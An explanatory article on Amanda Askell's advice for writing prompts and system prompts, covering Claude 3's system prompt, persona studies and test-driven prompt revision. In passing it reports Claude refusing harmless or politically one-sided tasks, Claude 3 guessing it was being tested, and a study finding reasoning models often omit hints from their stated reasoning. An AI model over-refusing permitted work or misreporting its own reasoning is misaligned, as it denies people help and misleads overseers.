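# Amanda Askell's advice on prompting and writing for language models

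## Askell's work and her explanation of Claude 3's system prompt, March 2024

Amanda Askell is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, where she leads the team that shapes the character of its model, Claude. She took a BPhil at Oxford and then a doctorate at New York University, with a thesis on infinite ethics, the problem of ranking outcomes that contain infinitely many people. She then joined the policy team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where she worked on human baselines for AI performance and on "AI safety via debate", in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result, as she writes in *About Me*. She left in 2021 to join the group that founded Anthropic, according to Valentine's interview for W Magazine, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026). In a 2024 profile, TIME reported that her nickname at Anthropic was the "Claude whisperer" and credited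 her more than anyone else with Claude's persona. She is also the main author of Claude's constitution, a document on the model's values that Anthropic uses in training.

Part of Askell's job is to write plain English instructions for a model, and since 2024 she has explained in public how she does it. In early March 2024, within days of Claude 3's release, she posted its system prompt on X, the instructions it received at the start of every conversation, and gave her reasons for them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024), in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, was pleased to see a company proudly document this text instead of hiding it.

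### Models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text and replies to the text it receives, called the prompt. A prompt may be a bare question or may include instructions, background and examples. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's first message and that applies to every reply in the conversation. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, compares it to a program's settings or preferences.

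Willison asked Claude Opus 4 "what model are you?" through Anthropic's API, which lets programmers send text straight to a model, without the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its own apps. The model replied that it was Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless and honest, but it didn't give its version. In the Claude app, the system prompt includes the version's name, so the same model can answer that it is Claude Opus 4.

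Developers can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training after the long initial training on text. Anthropic describes fine-tuning as the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, in a passage Willison reproduces in *7 posts tagged "amanda-askell"*. Behavior that comes from fine-tuning is present wherever the model is used. A system prompt works only where someone has included it, but its author can rewrite it in minutes.

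### The Claude 3 prompt, line by line

The prompt Askell posted was about 210 words long. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2024) copied it to his blog, together with her comments, in *What makes Claude Claude?*. Askell began by giving two reasons why Anthropic uses a system prompt. It supplies "live" information such as the date, which training cannot, and it lets the company customize the model a little after training and adjust its behavior until the next round of fine-tuning.

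The system prompt opens with Claude's name, its maker and the date, March 4, 2024. It then gives the knowledge cutoff, August 2023, which is when the text Claude learned from ends. People keep asking a model questions long after its cutoff, and without help it cannot tell how much time has passed. Askell wanted Claude to respond sensibly to these later questions, so Anthropic instructed it to answer the way "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would answer a person living on the current date. If a user in March 2024 asked who leads a certain country, for example, such an individual would give the name they knew and add that an election might have changed things. The description covers this case and many others without a separate rule for each.

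The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* argued that the phrase, which Andrew Curran had pointed out on X, helped to make Claude 3 talk as though it were self-aware. The article's example came from Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, who had Claude 3 search a large document for a piece of information that did not belong there. Claude found it and commented that someone might have planted it to see whether Claude was paying attention. This is weak evidence against the phrase, because The Decoder reported no trial of Claude 3 without it. ChatGPT did not behave this way even with Anthropic's prompt pasted into the chat, which the article attributed to OpenAI's own system prompt. Claude 3 was also the first model that Anthropic had fine-tuned for character, with traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, and that seems at least as likely a cause.

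Claude tended to ramble when a question was short and simple, so the system prompt includes an instruction to give concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex or open-ended ones. Askell commented only on the rambling. The instruction to be thorough is presumably there because a request for brevity alone would also shorten the answers to hard questions.

Anthropic had found that Claude was somewhat more likely to refuse tasks involving right-wing views than tasks involving left-wing views, even when both were within the Overton window, the range of opinion that a society accepts in mainstream debate. Askell's stated aim was to make Claude "less partisan in its refusals". Under the sentence she and her colleagues wrote in response, Claude helps with a task that involves expressing views held by a significant number of people, even if it "personally disagrees", and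 then discusses broader perspectives. The sentence applies equally to either party because it depends on how many people hold a view. Askell gave no refusal rates, so readers of the thread can't tell how large the gap was or how much the sentence reduced it.

The line on stereotypes addressed a similar imbalance. Claude was less likely to recognize harmful stereotyping when the target was a majority group. A general ban probably wouldn't have fixed this, because the model already avoided the stereotypes it recognized. So the sentence rules out stereotyping, explicitly including "the negative stereotyping of majority groups". Askell said the purpose was to reduce stereotyping across the board.

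The system prompt includes a sentence on controversial topics because asking Claude to be non-partisan could lead it to give a "both sides" treatment even to issues outside the Overton window. For example, a user who asks whether a well-documented atrocity took place should not get a case for each side. (This example is an illustration; Askell gave none in the thread, though TIME later mentioned climate change as a settled issue on which she had tuned Claude to avoid both-sidesism.) The added sentence has Claude offer careful thoughts and objective information without downplaying harmful content or implying that both sides have reasonable perspectives. Askell still wanted Claude to be willing to discuss such issues.

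Taken literally, that sentence goes too far. Many controversial topics have reasonable perspectives on both sides, and two sentences earlier the same prompt tells Claude to provide broader perspectives after a one-sided task. Someone who had read only the prompt could not have guessed that Askell was thinking of positions far outside the mainstream. The two instructions make more sense as opposing corrections to a model that leans too far one way and then the other than as a statement of what Anthropic believes about controversy.

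Askell called the next lines self-explanatory. They describe Claude as happy to help with all sorts of tasks and have it write code in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The last line tells Claude not to mention the instructions unless they are directly relevant to the user's question. Askell said this was to stop Claude from "excitedly telling you about its system prompt at every opportunity", not to keep the prompt secret, since Anthropic knew that extracting it is trivial.

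### Why lines come and go

Askell ended the thread by saying that system prompts change a lot and that she did not expect this one to last. Anthropic began publishing its apps' system prompts on August 26, 2024, which has let readers follow the changes since then. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* reported Albert's announcement that the company would log changes to the prompts. Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that every prompt was dated July 12.

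Anthropic kept some of the March text in later prompts. According to *System Prompts*, the company's running archive, the July 2024 prompt for Claude 3 Opus repeats the March sentences on widely held views, stereotypes and controversial topics word for word. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 still mentions majority groups, in a warning about humor that relies on stereotypes. By July 2024, however, the prompt for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had different wording on controversial topics. Anthropic had removed the clause about both sides and the request for objective information. It now instructed Claude to give clear information without remarking that the topic was sensitive and "without claiming to be presenting objective facts".

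The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Askell about this passage in November 2024, in an episode whose main guest was Anthropic's chief executive (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). She returned to the uneven refusals, in which Claude might decline a task about a right-wing politician but accept the equivalent task about a left-wing one. She did not want Claude to treat a common opinion as harmful merely because its own differed. She included the words about objectivity because early versions of the passage, meant to make Claude more neutral, led it to talk about how objective it was. She objected that a model with biases does not get rid of them by calling its opinions objective. She agreed with Fridman that each part of such a sentence serves a purpose.

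Fridman's other example was a line that had since been removed from the prompt. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt that Anthropic published in August told Claude to respond without filler such as "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!". It continued: "Claude avoids starting responses with the word 'Certainly' in any way." Askell said the model had picked up a habit in training of beginning nearly everything with "Certainly". She listed the other words to "trap the model" out of the whole pattern, because Claude would otherwise have swapped one affirmation for another. In her experience, naming the exact phrase and forbidding it helps, though she didn't explain why ("for whatever reason"). Anthropic then improved the training so that the habit faded, and the line was no longer needed.

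The dates in the archive fit her account. The ban is in the prompts of July 12 and September 9, 2024, but not in the October 22 prompt, which came with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The October prompt instead bans openings such as "I aim to be direct" and "I need to be honest", with the word NEVER in capitals. The new model seems to have lost one verbal tic and gained another. But the October prompt also has a new general instruction against rote words and phrases, so better training may not be the only reason the model stopped saying "Certainly".

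Askell was slightly rueful about capitals of that kind. When she works on a system prompt, she thinks about its effect on the model and only afterwards remembers that the public will read it too. She chooses words for the behavior they produce, so forceful wording in a published prompt is a poor guide to how much she cares. She told Fridman that she does not mind if Claude sometimes says "sure". She writes "never, ever" so that this happens perhaps a couple of percent of the time instead of 20 or 30 percent, though those figures were only rough illustrations.

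Askell said that developers correct some faults in the system prompt rather than through training mainly because it is easier and faster. They could in principle train a model to do anything a system prompt achieves, by generating data that shows the behavior and fine-tuning on it. But some faults come to light only once a fine-tuned model exists, and a prompt is easy to revise. She called prompting a "less robust but faster way" of solving problems, good for patching a fault or shifting a behavior slightly. The date has to be in the prompt because training can't keep it current. Other patches usually stay until a better-trained model makes them unnecessary, as happened with "Certainly".

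Fixing a model's behavior through the system prompt has limits. Anthropic's app prompts don't apply to the API, so programmers who use it still encounter any fault the company fixes only in the prompt. Added text can also change other behavior unintentionally, as the "both sides" problem had already shown. Askell told Fridman that when Anthropic turned on a feature called artifacts by default, the system prompt changed and Claude's behavior changed slightly with it. She advised people who had preferred the earlier Claude to try turning the feature off. By May 2025, Claude's prompt had grown to 16,739 words by Breunig's count, about eighty times the length of the March 2024 text, although the largest part described tools the model could use rather than how it should behave.

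Fridman asked Askell whether she felt pressure writing text that so many people's conversations would depend on. She said she felt responsibility more than pressure, and that a system prompt will never be perfect, so one has to keep revising it. While working on one, she runs it against thousands of prompts and tries to imagine what people will want from Claude. The following month she condensed this habit into a rule to write the tests before the system prompt.

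## Writing for a capable reader who lacks context: the roundtable of September 2024

In September 2024, six months after her thread on Claude 3's system prompt, Askell joined three colleagues for a filmed discussion that Anthropic put on YouTube as "AI prompt engineering: A deep dive". Prompt engineering means writing a prompt, testing it on many inputs and revising it until the model does what the prompt's author wants. *27 Prompt Engineering Tips from Expert Prompt Engineers at Anthropic*, by the blogger Kennedy, describes the four speakers' different jobs. Askell led a team that fine-tuned models, and Alex Albert by then ran developer relations. David Hershey helped business customers build products with Claude. Zack Witten, who had previously done the same work, was developing teaching materials and prompt-generating tools.

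All four thought a prompt's author has to write down what the model can't know. They agreed less about whether to give the model a role.

### The temporary worker and the educated layperson

Askell asks authors to imagine that their company has hired a bright temporary worker who doesn't know what the company does or what the job is. The worker can do good work once someone explains the task. *3 AI prompts you can use to be more successful at work* (Fore, 2025) reports her advice that the explanation should cover the task's purpose, the tone, the recipient and the end goal, including anything the author would normally take for granted.

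Askell also said she had spent years writing for an educated layperson "who's really smart but doesn't know anything about this topic", explaining complex ideas without talking down or becoming inaccurate. When students gave her a paper she couldn't follow, she would ask them to explain the argument aloud. They often did so very well, and she would tell them to write that down. Hershey does much the same with customers whose prompts aren't working. He asks what they want the model to do, then tells them that their answer is the prompt.

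The temporary worker is unfamiliar with the employer, while the layperson is unfamiliar with the subject. A current language model usually has knowledge of the subject, sometimes more than the person writing the prompt, but it lacks details about the workplace, such as the error in the report sent out last month or the finance director's hatred of pie charts. Imagining a temp as the reader is therefore the better way to decide what a prompt should include. Imagining a layperson helps more with phrasing, because someone writing for an outsider defines terms and doesn't skip steps.

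Hershey thought the hard part was noticing what to explain. He found it "immensely challenging" to separate what he knew from what Claude knew and write it down. A human temp makes this easier by asking questions, but models in 2024 often answered without asking any, as BriefRead's *AI prompt engineering* notes in its summary of the video. The prompt writer therefore had to work out the questions in advance.

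Anthropic's documentation gives similar advice through other comparisons, which readers easily mistake for Askell's. The company has compared Claude to a brilliant new employee who lacks context. Its guide for developers also has a "golden rule of clear prompting", which is to show the prompt to a friend or colleague and see whether they can follow it and produce the right result. A later wording adds that the colleague should ideally have "minimal context on the task". Fore credits that sentence to Anthropic's website but prints it directly after Askell's advice. Kennedy puts Askell's comparison to a temporary worker under a heading about a smart intern.

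Askell's advice overlaps with the golden rule, since she also recommends giving your prompts to other people. But her temp is imaginary, and the golden rule calls for an actual person, who may be confused by something the writer would never have thought to explain. A colleague from the next desk is a poor choice, because they know what the company does and will fill the gaps without noticing. That is presumably why Anthropic added the words about minimal context.

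An example from the same documentation shows how rules differ from context. Anthropic starts with a one-line request to remove all personally identifiable information from a text. The improved version explains that the aim is to anonymize the text, lists what to replace with "XXX" (names, phone numbers, and home and email addresses), and says what to do if the text contains none of these. This version is clearly better, but its list omits passport numbers, so a reader who followed the steps exactly would leave one in. If the prompt also explained that the text was going to an outside research group that must not be able to identify anyone, a bright temp would remove the passport number too.

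### A prompt for grading charts

Askell's example was a prompt that asks a model to grade the quality of charts from A to F. The prompts below illustrate this example but don't use her wording.

A hurried author might write only "Grade this chart from A to F." A temp who found that note on their desk wouldn't know whether to reward accuracy, good looks or ease of reading, or who the chart was for. The model is no better placed, and it will probably return a grade anyway. A fuller version might read:

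> We publish a monthly report for hospital managers, who mostly read it on their phones and have no training in statistics. Before it goes out, we want to find any charts that would confuse or mislead them. Please grade the attached chart from A to F. Give it an A if a busy manager would get the main point within ten seconds, and an F if they would come away believing something false. Another team chooses the colors, so please ignore those.

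The prompt now includes a purpose, an audience and criteria. The purpose and audience help with problems that the criteria don't mention. For instance, the prompt doesn't mention label size, but a reader who knows that the managers use phones has a reason to mark down a chart with tiny labels. Askell's "highly informed individual" in the Claude 3 system prompt worked in the same way.

Askell gave the example of someone uploading a picture of a goat when the prompt asks the model to grade charts. She used it because models tend to follow instructions exactly, and these instructions allow only five grades, none of which fits. If the model gives the goat an F, anyone who counts the month's F grades will think the chart designers are doing worse than they are. The prompt's author can prevent this by adding one sentence: "If the image isn't a chart, write 'not a chart' instead of a grade." The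 goat is an edge case, an unusual or borderline input for which the instructions give no clear answer. The speakers also warned against concentrating on edge cases before the prompt handles ordinary inputs reliably, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic experts share top tips for effective AI prompting*.

Before she runs a prompt, Askell also gives the draft to the model and tells it not to do the task yet, but to say what is unclear or what it doesn't understand. For the chart prompt, the model might ask what to do with an image that contains two charts. It might also point out a more serious gap, which is that nobody can tell whether a chart is misleading without seeing the figures behind it. The author could then attach the figures, or limit the task to faults visible in the image.

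This check takes a minute and doesn't require a colleague. It will miss any instruction that the model misreads without noticing, so the author still has to read the resulting grades. In 2024 the author also had to remember to ask, though Askell expected models to eventually ask more of the questions themselves.

### Honesty and personas

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as "you are a teacher". Askell advised against this when the role misdescribes the task. According to Kennedy, her example was "Pretend you are a teacher grading a quiz." She preferred to tell the model that she needed help grading a quiz and then describe the job. She argued that models were becoming more capable and more aware of how people use them, and that someone who describes a different task can't expect the model to do the real one well.

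The damage is easiest to see when the story and the real purpose call for different work. Suppose a researcher wants questions for testing a language model but asks for "a quiz for your ninth-grade class". The model would sensibly write questions suited to fourteen-year-olds and their schoolwork, and the researcher might then blame it for making them too easy. If the researcher stated the real purpose, the model could also use whatever it knows about testing language models.

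Hershey took the same view of products. If a company puts Claude in a support window on its website, he would say so in the prompt, including that the model is writing on the company's behalf. The author needn't pretend that the model is a human employee.

Witten disagreed in part. In the chart task, he said, telling the model to grade charts like a high school teacher had conveyed the task effectively. The instruction is a comparison, so it doesn't tell the model anything false. It also conveys things that are tedious to spell out, such as how bad a piece of work must be to get an F. But high school teachers grade differently from one another, and the comparison doesn't describe the chart's actual reader, such as a hospital manager looking at it on a phone.

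They seem to disagree less than the argument suggests. According to BriefRead's summary, the group accepted role prompts as long as they didn't replace the details of the task. An author can write "grade these as a high school teacher would" alongside an accurate description of the report and its readers. Askell's objection applies when the author omits that description or tells the model that the charts are homework.

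### Personas in controlled studies

Researchers have since run many controlled studies of personas. The main ones from 2025 and 2026 compare prompts with and without a role, or with different roles. They don't compare false descriptions of a task with true ones, so they are good evidence about whether a persona is worth adding but only indirect evidence about whether describing the task honestly helps.

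On accuracy they mostly favor Askell. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the effects were small, uneven and hard to predict. The review includes a 2025 paper by Savir Basil, Ethan Mollick and others, whose title states that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a loss. It studied 12 personas on six open models, which anyone can download and run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B solved a simple probability problem about two dice without a persona but got it wrong in the role of a math expert. Mistral-7B is a small, old model by the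 standards of late 2026, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current ones.

Personas did better on tone and presentation. Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another model scores out of ten. Long expert personas raised the scores in five of its eight categories, including writing, and lowered them in math, coding and the humanities. One task was to write an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. With a writing persona, the model included a subject line and a list of specific points to comment on, and its score rose from 7 to 9. The person writing the prompt could have asked for both features without using a persona. Two models trained to reason at length did better on reasoning, coding and science with any persona, whether or not its expertise matched the task, so the extra text probably mattered more than the role.

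*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a single model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked it 1,140 open-ended questions across 38 expert roles, and another model, which was not shown which prompt had produced each answer, scored the answers out of five. Adding a line such as "You are an expert economist" left accuracy unchanged at 4.05, raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. With longer role descriptions, which software matched to each question, depth rose to 3.92 and clarity fell to 4.55. The researchers had written those descriptions to encourage professional terminology, so some loss of clarity was expected, but the one-line role reduced clarity too. Overall, the matched roles did slightly better than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and worse on requests for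 an explanation (4.32 against 4.44).

Ji and colleagues used newer models and more natural prompts. They collected real conversations in which a user had assigned a role, made a second version of each request without the role, and ran both on eight models. Both versions included the same checkable requirements, such as an exact number of sentences or a ban on commas. With the role, strict compliance fell in every model, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest drop but gained nothing in depth of expertise, while GPT-5.4 gained about 8 points and the four Qwen models gained 18 to 20.

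The same study contains the best case for Witten's side. One request was for code to detect and predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the answer was a generic plan for a prediction model. With the four words "as a data scientist" added, the model chose methods suited to data with few sepsis cases, and warned that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The score for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of five. A short comparison can evidently carry a lot of information. But the version without a role had nothing in its place, and Askell would have advised describing who needed the code and what for. Ji and colleagues didn't test such a prompt, so their study can't establish how much of the gain came from the role itself.

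Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested grading like a teacher fairly directly in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*. They had models grade the exams of 570 computer vision students. Two people had already graded each exam, and their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. The best model, in the role of "a strict but fair teaching assistant", came within 1.64 points of the two graders' average. The researchers then tried a three-sentence persona that called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the lowest defensible score for flawed work, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With this persona, 14 of 17 open models graded so inaccurately that their grades were useless.

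The ban on partial credit was enough on its own to make two of the three models examined stop grading and give essentially every student zero. It contradicted the rubric in the same prompt, which awarded partial credit. The sentence about a harsh assistant, on its own, changed the three models' results by less than two points. Under the full persona, Claude Opus 5 and the other leading closed models marked more harshly but kept grading, and Claude's average error rose from 3.54 to 5.17 points. On a second exam, from a machine learning course, the same persona improved the grading of seven of the 17 open models, because most of them had been too generous before.

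An instructor who writes "never give partial credit" may only mean "be tough", but several of these models followed the rule literally. For a chart grader, whether the prompt casts the model as a teacher or some other judge probably matters much less than whether the author really means the accompanying rules. That fits Askell's advice to describe the actual task, and suggests that Witten's high school teacher does little harm. But every prompt in the study included some kind of teaching assistant, so Habibullah and colleagues' results don't show whether the models would have graded better with no role.

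### Typos and examples

Askell said she often leaves out capitals and punctuation and doesn't fix her typos. Witten granted that perfect grammar might not improve the answers directly, but he thought attention to detail made for better prompts, because people who reread a prompt often enough to improve it will fix the typos along the way. Both can be right if typos reflect haste but don't themselves make the answers worse.

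She also had a reservation about the sample inputs and outputs that many authors include in prompts to show a model what they mean. These examples work well when every answer should have the same format, as businesses usually want. Askell uses fewer when she wants varied output, because the model tends to stick to the pattern it has seen. If a prompt for quiz questions includes three samples about European capitals, for instance, many of the new questions are likely to be about geography. According to BriefRead's report on the same discussion, researchers can reduce the problem by choosing examples that illustrate the task but don't closely resemble the material the model will work on.

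Anthropic's programmers later came to a similar view from practical experience. In July 2026 Thariq Shihipar, who works on the coding tool Claude Code, said that early Claude 4 models had needed a lot of examples in the system prompt. With the newest models, removing them was "extremely helpful", because Claude "was just more creative than the examples we gave it". This surprised Willison, who interviewed him in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), since giving examples was one of his own top tips. Claude Code still gives older models the longer prompt.

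## Testing and revising a prompt, November and December 2024

Two months after the roundtable, Lex Fridman asked Askell what it takes to write a great prompt. Much of her earlier advice concerned the first draft, but this time she mainly described how she tries a draft on awkward cases, reads the results and changes the wording. In December she reduced the procedure to four steps in a short post.

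### Defining the property

Askell said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that philosophy had been "weirdly helpful" for prompting. Philosophers can seldom settle a question by experiment, so a vague writer could get away with a lot. They guard against this by demanding extreme clarity, which she called an "anti-bullshit device". They define their terms and work through every objection, so that anyone could pick up a paper and know exactly what it means. She admitted the result can be dry.

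Askell does "mini versions of philosophy" when she writes prompts. If she wants a model to check answers for some property, she names the property and then writes down what she means by it. Her example was a prompt for deciding whether a response is rude or polite, which she called a whole philosophical question in itself. She didn't offer definitions in the interview, so the prompts and emails below are invented.

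Suppose a shop wants to find the rude emails among those its support staff send to customers. A first version of the prompt might be:

> Label this email "rude" or "polite". An email is rude if it insults the customer or uses hostile language. Otherwise it is polite.

Askell's next step is to put herself in the model's position and look for the exact case she would misunderstand. One candidate is "As the instructions we have now sent you twice explain, the switch is on the left. Have a wonderful day!" This contains no insult and no hostile word, so the model labels it polite. The model has applied the definition correctly. The author had defined rudeness by vocabulary, though what customers resent is contempt, so the author adds a sentence:

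> An email is also rude if it implies that the customer is stupid or careless, however courteous the wording.

On a new trial, the model labels the email rude. The author then tries a similar one: "You may have missed the attachment to my last email, so here it is again." The model also calls this one rude because it implies the customer overlooked something, though most people would call it tactful.

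The author could write a third rule, or could put both emails into the prompt, correctly labeled, and explain that the first reproaches the customer for an oversight while the second helps them deal with it. Askell does this with cases "right at the edge" of what she wants, as another way to describe the property. A dozen obvious insults would teach the model less, since it would recognize those anyway.

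In this example the author didn't fully know what they meant by "rude" until the second email came back with the wrong label. Askell similarly said that in her own work, understanding what she wants is often half the task.

### Writing the tests first

Getting two emails right doesn't show how the prompt will do on the next thousand. In her December post, which Willison quoted on his blog, Askell called test-driven development the "boring yet crucial secret" of good system prompts. In programming, the term means writing a program's tests before writing the program itself. "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them," she wrote.

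Askell starts by collecting messages that the model responds to badly by default. She then finds a system prompt that corrects those responses, looks for messages where the model misapplies the prompt, and fixes the prompt. She then expands the test set, the fixed collection of inputs she uses to compare versions of the prompt, and repeats the process.

The rude-or-polite example began with a definition instead, because a prompt that sorts emails has to say what the labels mean. In a chat assistant, the model already handles most messages well, so an author who writes the system prompt before looking for failures will probably include instructions for things that were never wrong. Starting from failures gives each line a reason to be there and lets the author test later whether it is still needed.

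Looking for misapplied instructions is the easiest step to skip. Suppose the shop tries its prompts on 40 other emails, of which its managers consider 20 rude and 20 polite. These results are invented too:

| Prompt | Rude emails labeled correctly | Polite emails labeled correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First definition | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 33 of 40 |
| With the sentence on implied carelessness | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 32 of 40 |
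| With the two borderline emails as well | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 36 of 40 |

With the added sentence, the prompt catches five of the six rude emails that the first prompt missed, but it also wrongly flags six more polite emails, so it classifies fewer emails correctly overall. An author who tested only the six missed emails would see the improvement and not the new errors. Whether the third prompt is the best depends on its use. If a manager will read every flagged email anyway, false alarms do little harm and the second prompt might be preferable.

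The two borderline emails can't be in the test set, because the prompt now reveals their labels. An author who keeps revising against the same 40 emails will also fit the prompt to those 40, which is a good reason to keep adding new ones.

Anthropic's programmers have run into the same problem. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison in July 2026 that her team had found instructions in Claude Code's system prompt that were right about 90 percent of the time. One was to always verify changes to the visible part of an app, which is sensible after a redesign but wasteful when the user wants a quick change to one piece of text. The team reworded it to cover "larger changes", but Wu criticized the new version because it doesn't define a large change.

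Sometimes an author knowingly accepts the new errors. As Shihipar wrote in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code's prompt used to tell Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The rule was wrong for complicated code and for users who wanted more detailed notes, but the team kept it because older models often wrote incorrect comments. With newer models, the team could replace the rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

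Wu's team bases some of its tests on user complaints, such as Claude Code telling users to go to sleep, or stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. The team ranks these complaints and builds tests for them one by one. But when Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a change to the system prompt had improved the results, Wu said no.

The roundtable speakers had also recommended repeated testing. Hershey wanted authors to use realistic inputs, and Witten warned that people who don't read the outputs miss mistakes, according to Kennedy. Tidy emails written by the author would be a poor test for the shop, whose staff presumably write in a hurry. And if the prompt scores 36 out of 40, someone has to read the four errors to find out what they have in common.

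Askell told Fridman that for an ordinary request it is fine just to ask for what you want, and that prompting really matters when you want the "top 2%" of a model's performance. Fridman had asked Claude for interesting questions and found the results only okay. She said that in his place she would paste in questions that had worked well before and ask for others at least as good, or tell Claude that its first list was trite.

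She would work much harder on a prompt that classifies things, creates data or is part of a company's product. She says people revise important prompts hundreds or thousands of times. The 2 percent figure was informal, and a bad instruction can cause a far larger loss. In the exam-grading study by Habibullah and colleagues, one sentence against partial credit made two models stop grading altogether.

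### Rereading a failed prompt

When Fridman asked what she would tell someone new to Claude, Askell said that people worry about treating models too much like humans. She thought the worry was valid, but that people also often treat them not enough like humans. For example, she said that when someone complains that Claude refused a harmless task, she can see why it refused when she looks at the exact wording of the prompt.

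She gave no example of such a wording, but a gardener might ask, "How do I get rid of my neighbor's cat for good?" and mean that they want to keep it off the vegetable beds. A stranger who was handed that question on a slip of paper might well hesitate to answer.

Askell advised users to "have empathy for the model" by rereading their message as a newcomer would and asking what in it could have led them to the same response. If the model chose the wrong programming language, perhaps the user never named one and it had to guess, so the user can ask for Python next time. The exercise is about how a text reads to someone who has only the text, and doesn't depend on whether Claude has feelings.

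One person can easily make both mistakes. A user who expects Claude to know what was decided at yesterday's meeting is treating it too much like a colleague, and the same user may then blame a refusal on a malfunction without checking their own wording, which treats Claude too little like a reader. Wu's advice to programmers, which is close to Askell's, is to consider how a well-intentioned human could misinterpret the instruction.

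A prompt's author has to reread everything the model receives, including text they have forgotten about. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, the essayist Gwern describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models couldn't do even the simplest copyediting of his blog posts. Gwern doubted this and traced the trouble to an old ChatGPT system prompt rather than the copyediting request itself.

A human reader is an imperfect stand-in for a model, because models also make mistakes that no person would. Askell expected people to need the exercise less as models improved, and said in 2024 that this was already happening.

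### Asking the model what went wrong

Sometimes Askell asks the model why it made an error and has it quote the words in the prompt that led to it. She told Fridman that this doesn't always work and that you can't know whether the answer is fully accurate.

A 2025 paper by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, supports her caution. The researchers added hints to prompts containing multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

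The models in that study wrote their reasoning before answering, while Askell asks for an explanation afterwards. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report a case closer to hers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of carrying the one, but when they traced the computation inside the model, they found that one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. All three models are old by now, and newer ones may explain themselves better.

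Askell's other question avoids much of this difficulty. She asks the model what she could have said to prevent the error, has it write that as an instruction, and tries the instruction, often in a new conversation. If it fails, she tells the model and asks for another idea. The instruction may work even if the model was wrong about the cause, and testing it shows whether it does. A new conversation is a better test because in the old one the model has already read her complaint and might get the answer right for that reason alone.

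Another reason to prefer this question with current models is that, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, telling the model to explain its internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal. Asking for a better instruction doesn't require that explanation, so it should cause less trouble. Anthropic also found that separate checkers, which start without the earlier conversation, tend to do better than a model criticizing its own work. The shop could therefore give its prompt and the mislabeled email to a second copy of Claude and ask it where the wording misleads.

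### A hundred conversations or thousands of questions

Askell spends much of her time with Claude mapping its behavior. She sends a message, alters it and compares the responses. She told Fridman that each exchange is very informative because it predicts others, and that you might learn less from thousands of slightly varied questions than from "a hundred really well-selected questions".

If you ask a model for a poem about the sun, Askell said, you usually get something fairly benign that rhymes. She suspected that this was close to an average of what most people find acceptable, and compared it to the bland opinions of politicians who have to please everyone. So she writes a very long prompt telling Claude that this is its chance to be fully creative. She asks it to think for a long time and write a poem that expresses its own ideas, including about how a poem should be structured. She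 found the results much better, though probably more divisive.

Askell reported no blind comparison, so the evidence for the long prompt is her own taste. But a large survey could easily have missed what she noticed. Averaging many readers' scores may well favor an inoffensive poem over one that some readers love and others dislike. Close reading also turns up faults that nobody had thought to test for, such as how often Claude began with "Certainly".

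Askell can't measure how often something happens from a hundred conversations, though. If a fault occurs once in a thousand typical conversations, someone who reads a hundred has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Askell would have a better chance if she chose questions likely to expose the fault, but then her conversations wouldn't be typical, and she couldn't estimate the rate from them.

Comparisons need even more data. Suppose a model refuses 6 percent of tasks about right-wing politicians and 3 percent of equivalent tasks about left-wing ones. The percentages are invented, but Askell wanted to close a gap like this in Claude 3. With a hundred tasks of each kind, she would expect about six refusals and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She would need roughly 750 of each to detect the gap reliably, so thousands of nearly identical questions suit this purpose.

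Her December procedure combines the two methods. She finds failures in conversation, then uses the test set to check whether a new prompt has reduced them and what else it has changed.

### Borderline examples in 2026

When Askell described putting borderline cases into prompts, Anthropic was telling customers in its 2024 documentation to include three to five examples, adding, "More examples = better performance". It had also suggested to businesses that some examples should be difficult or borderline.

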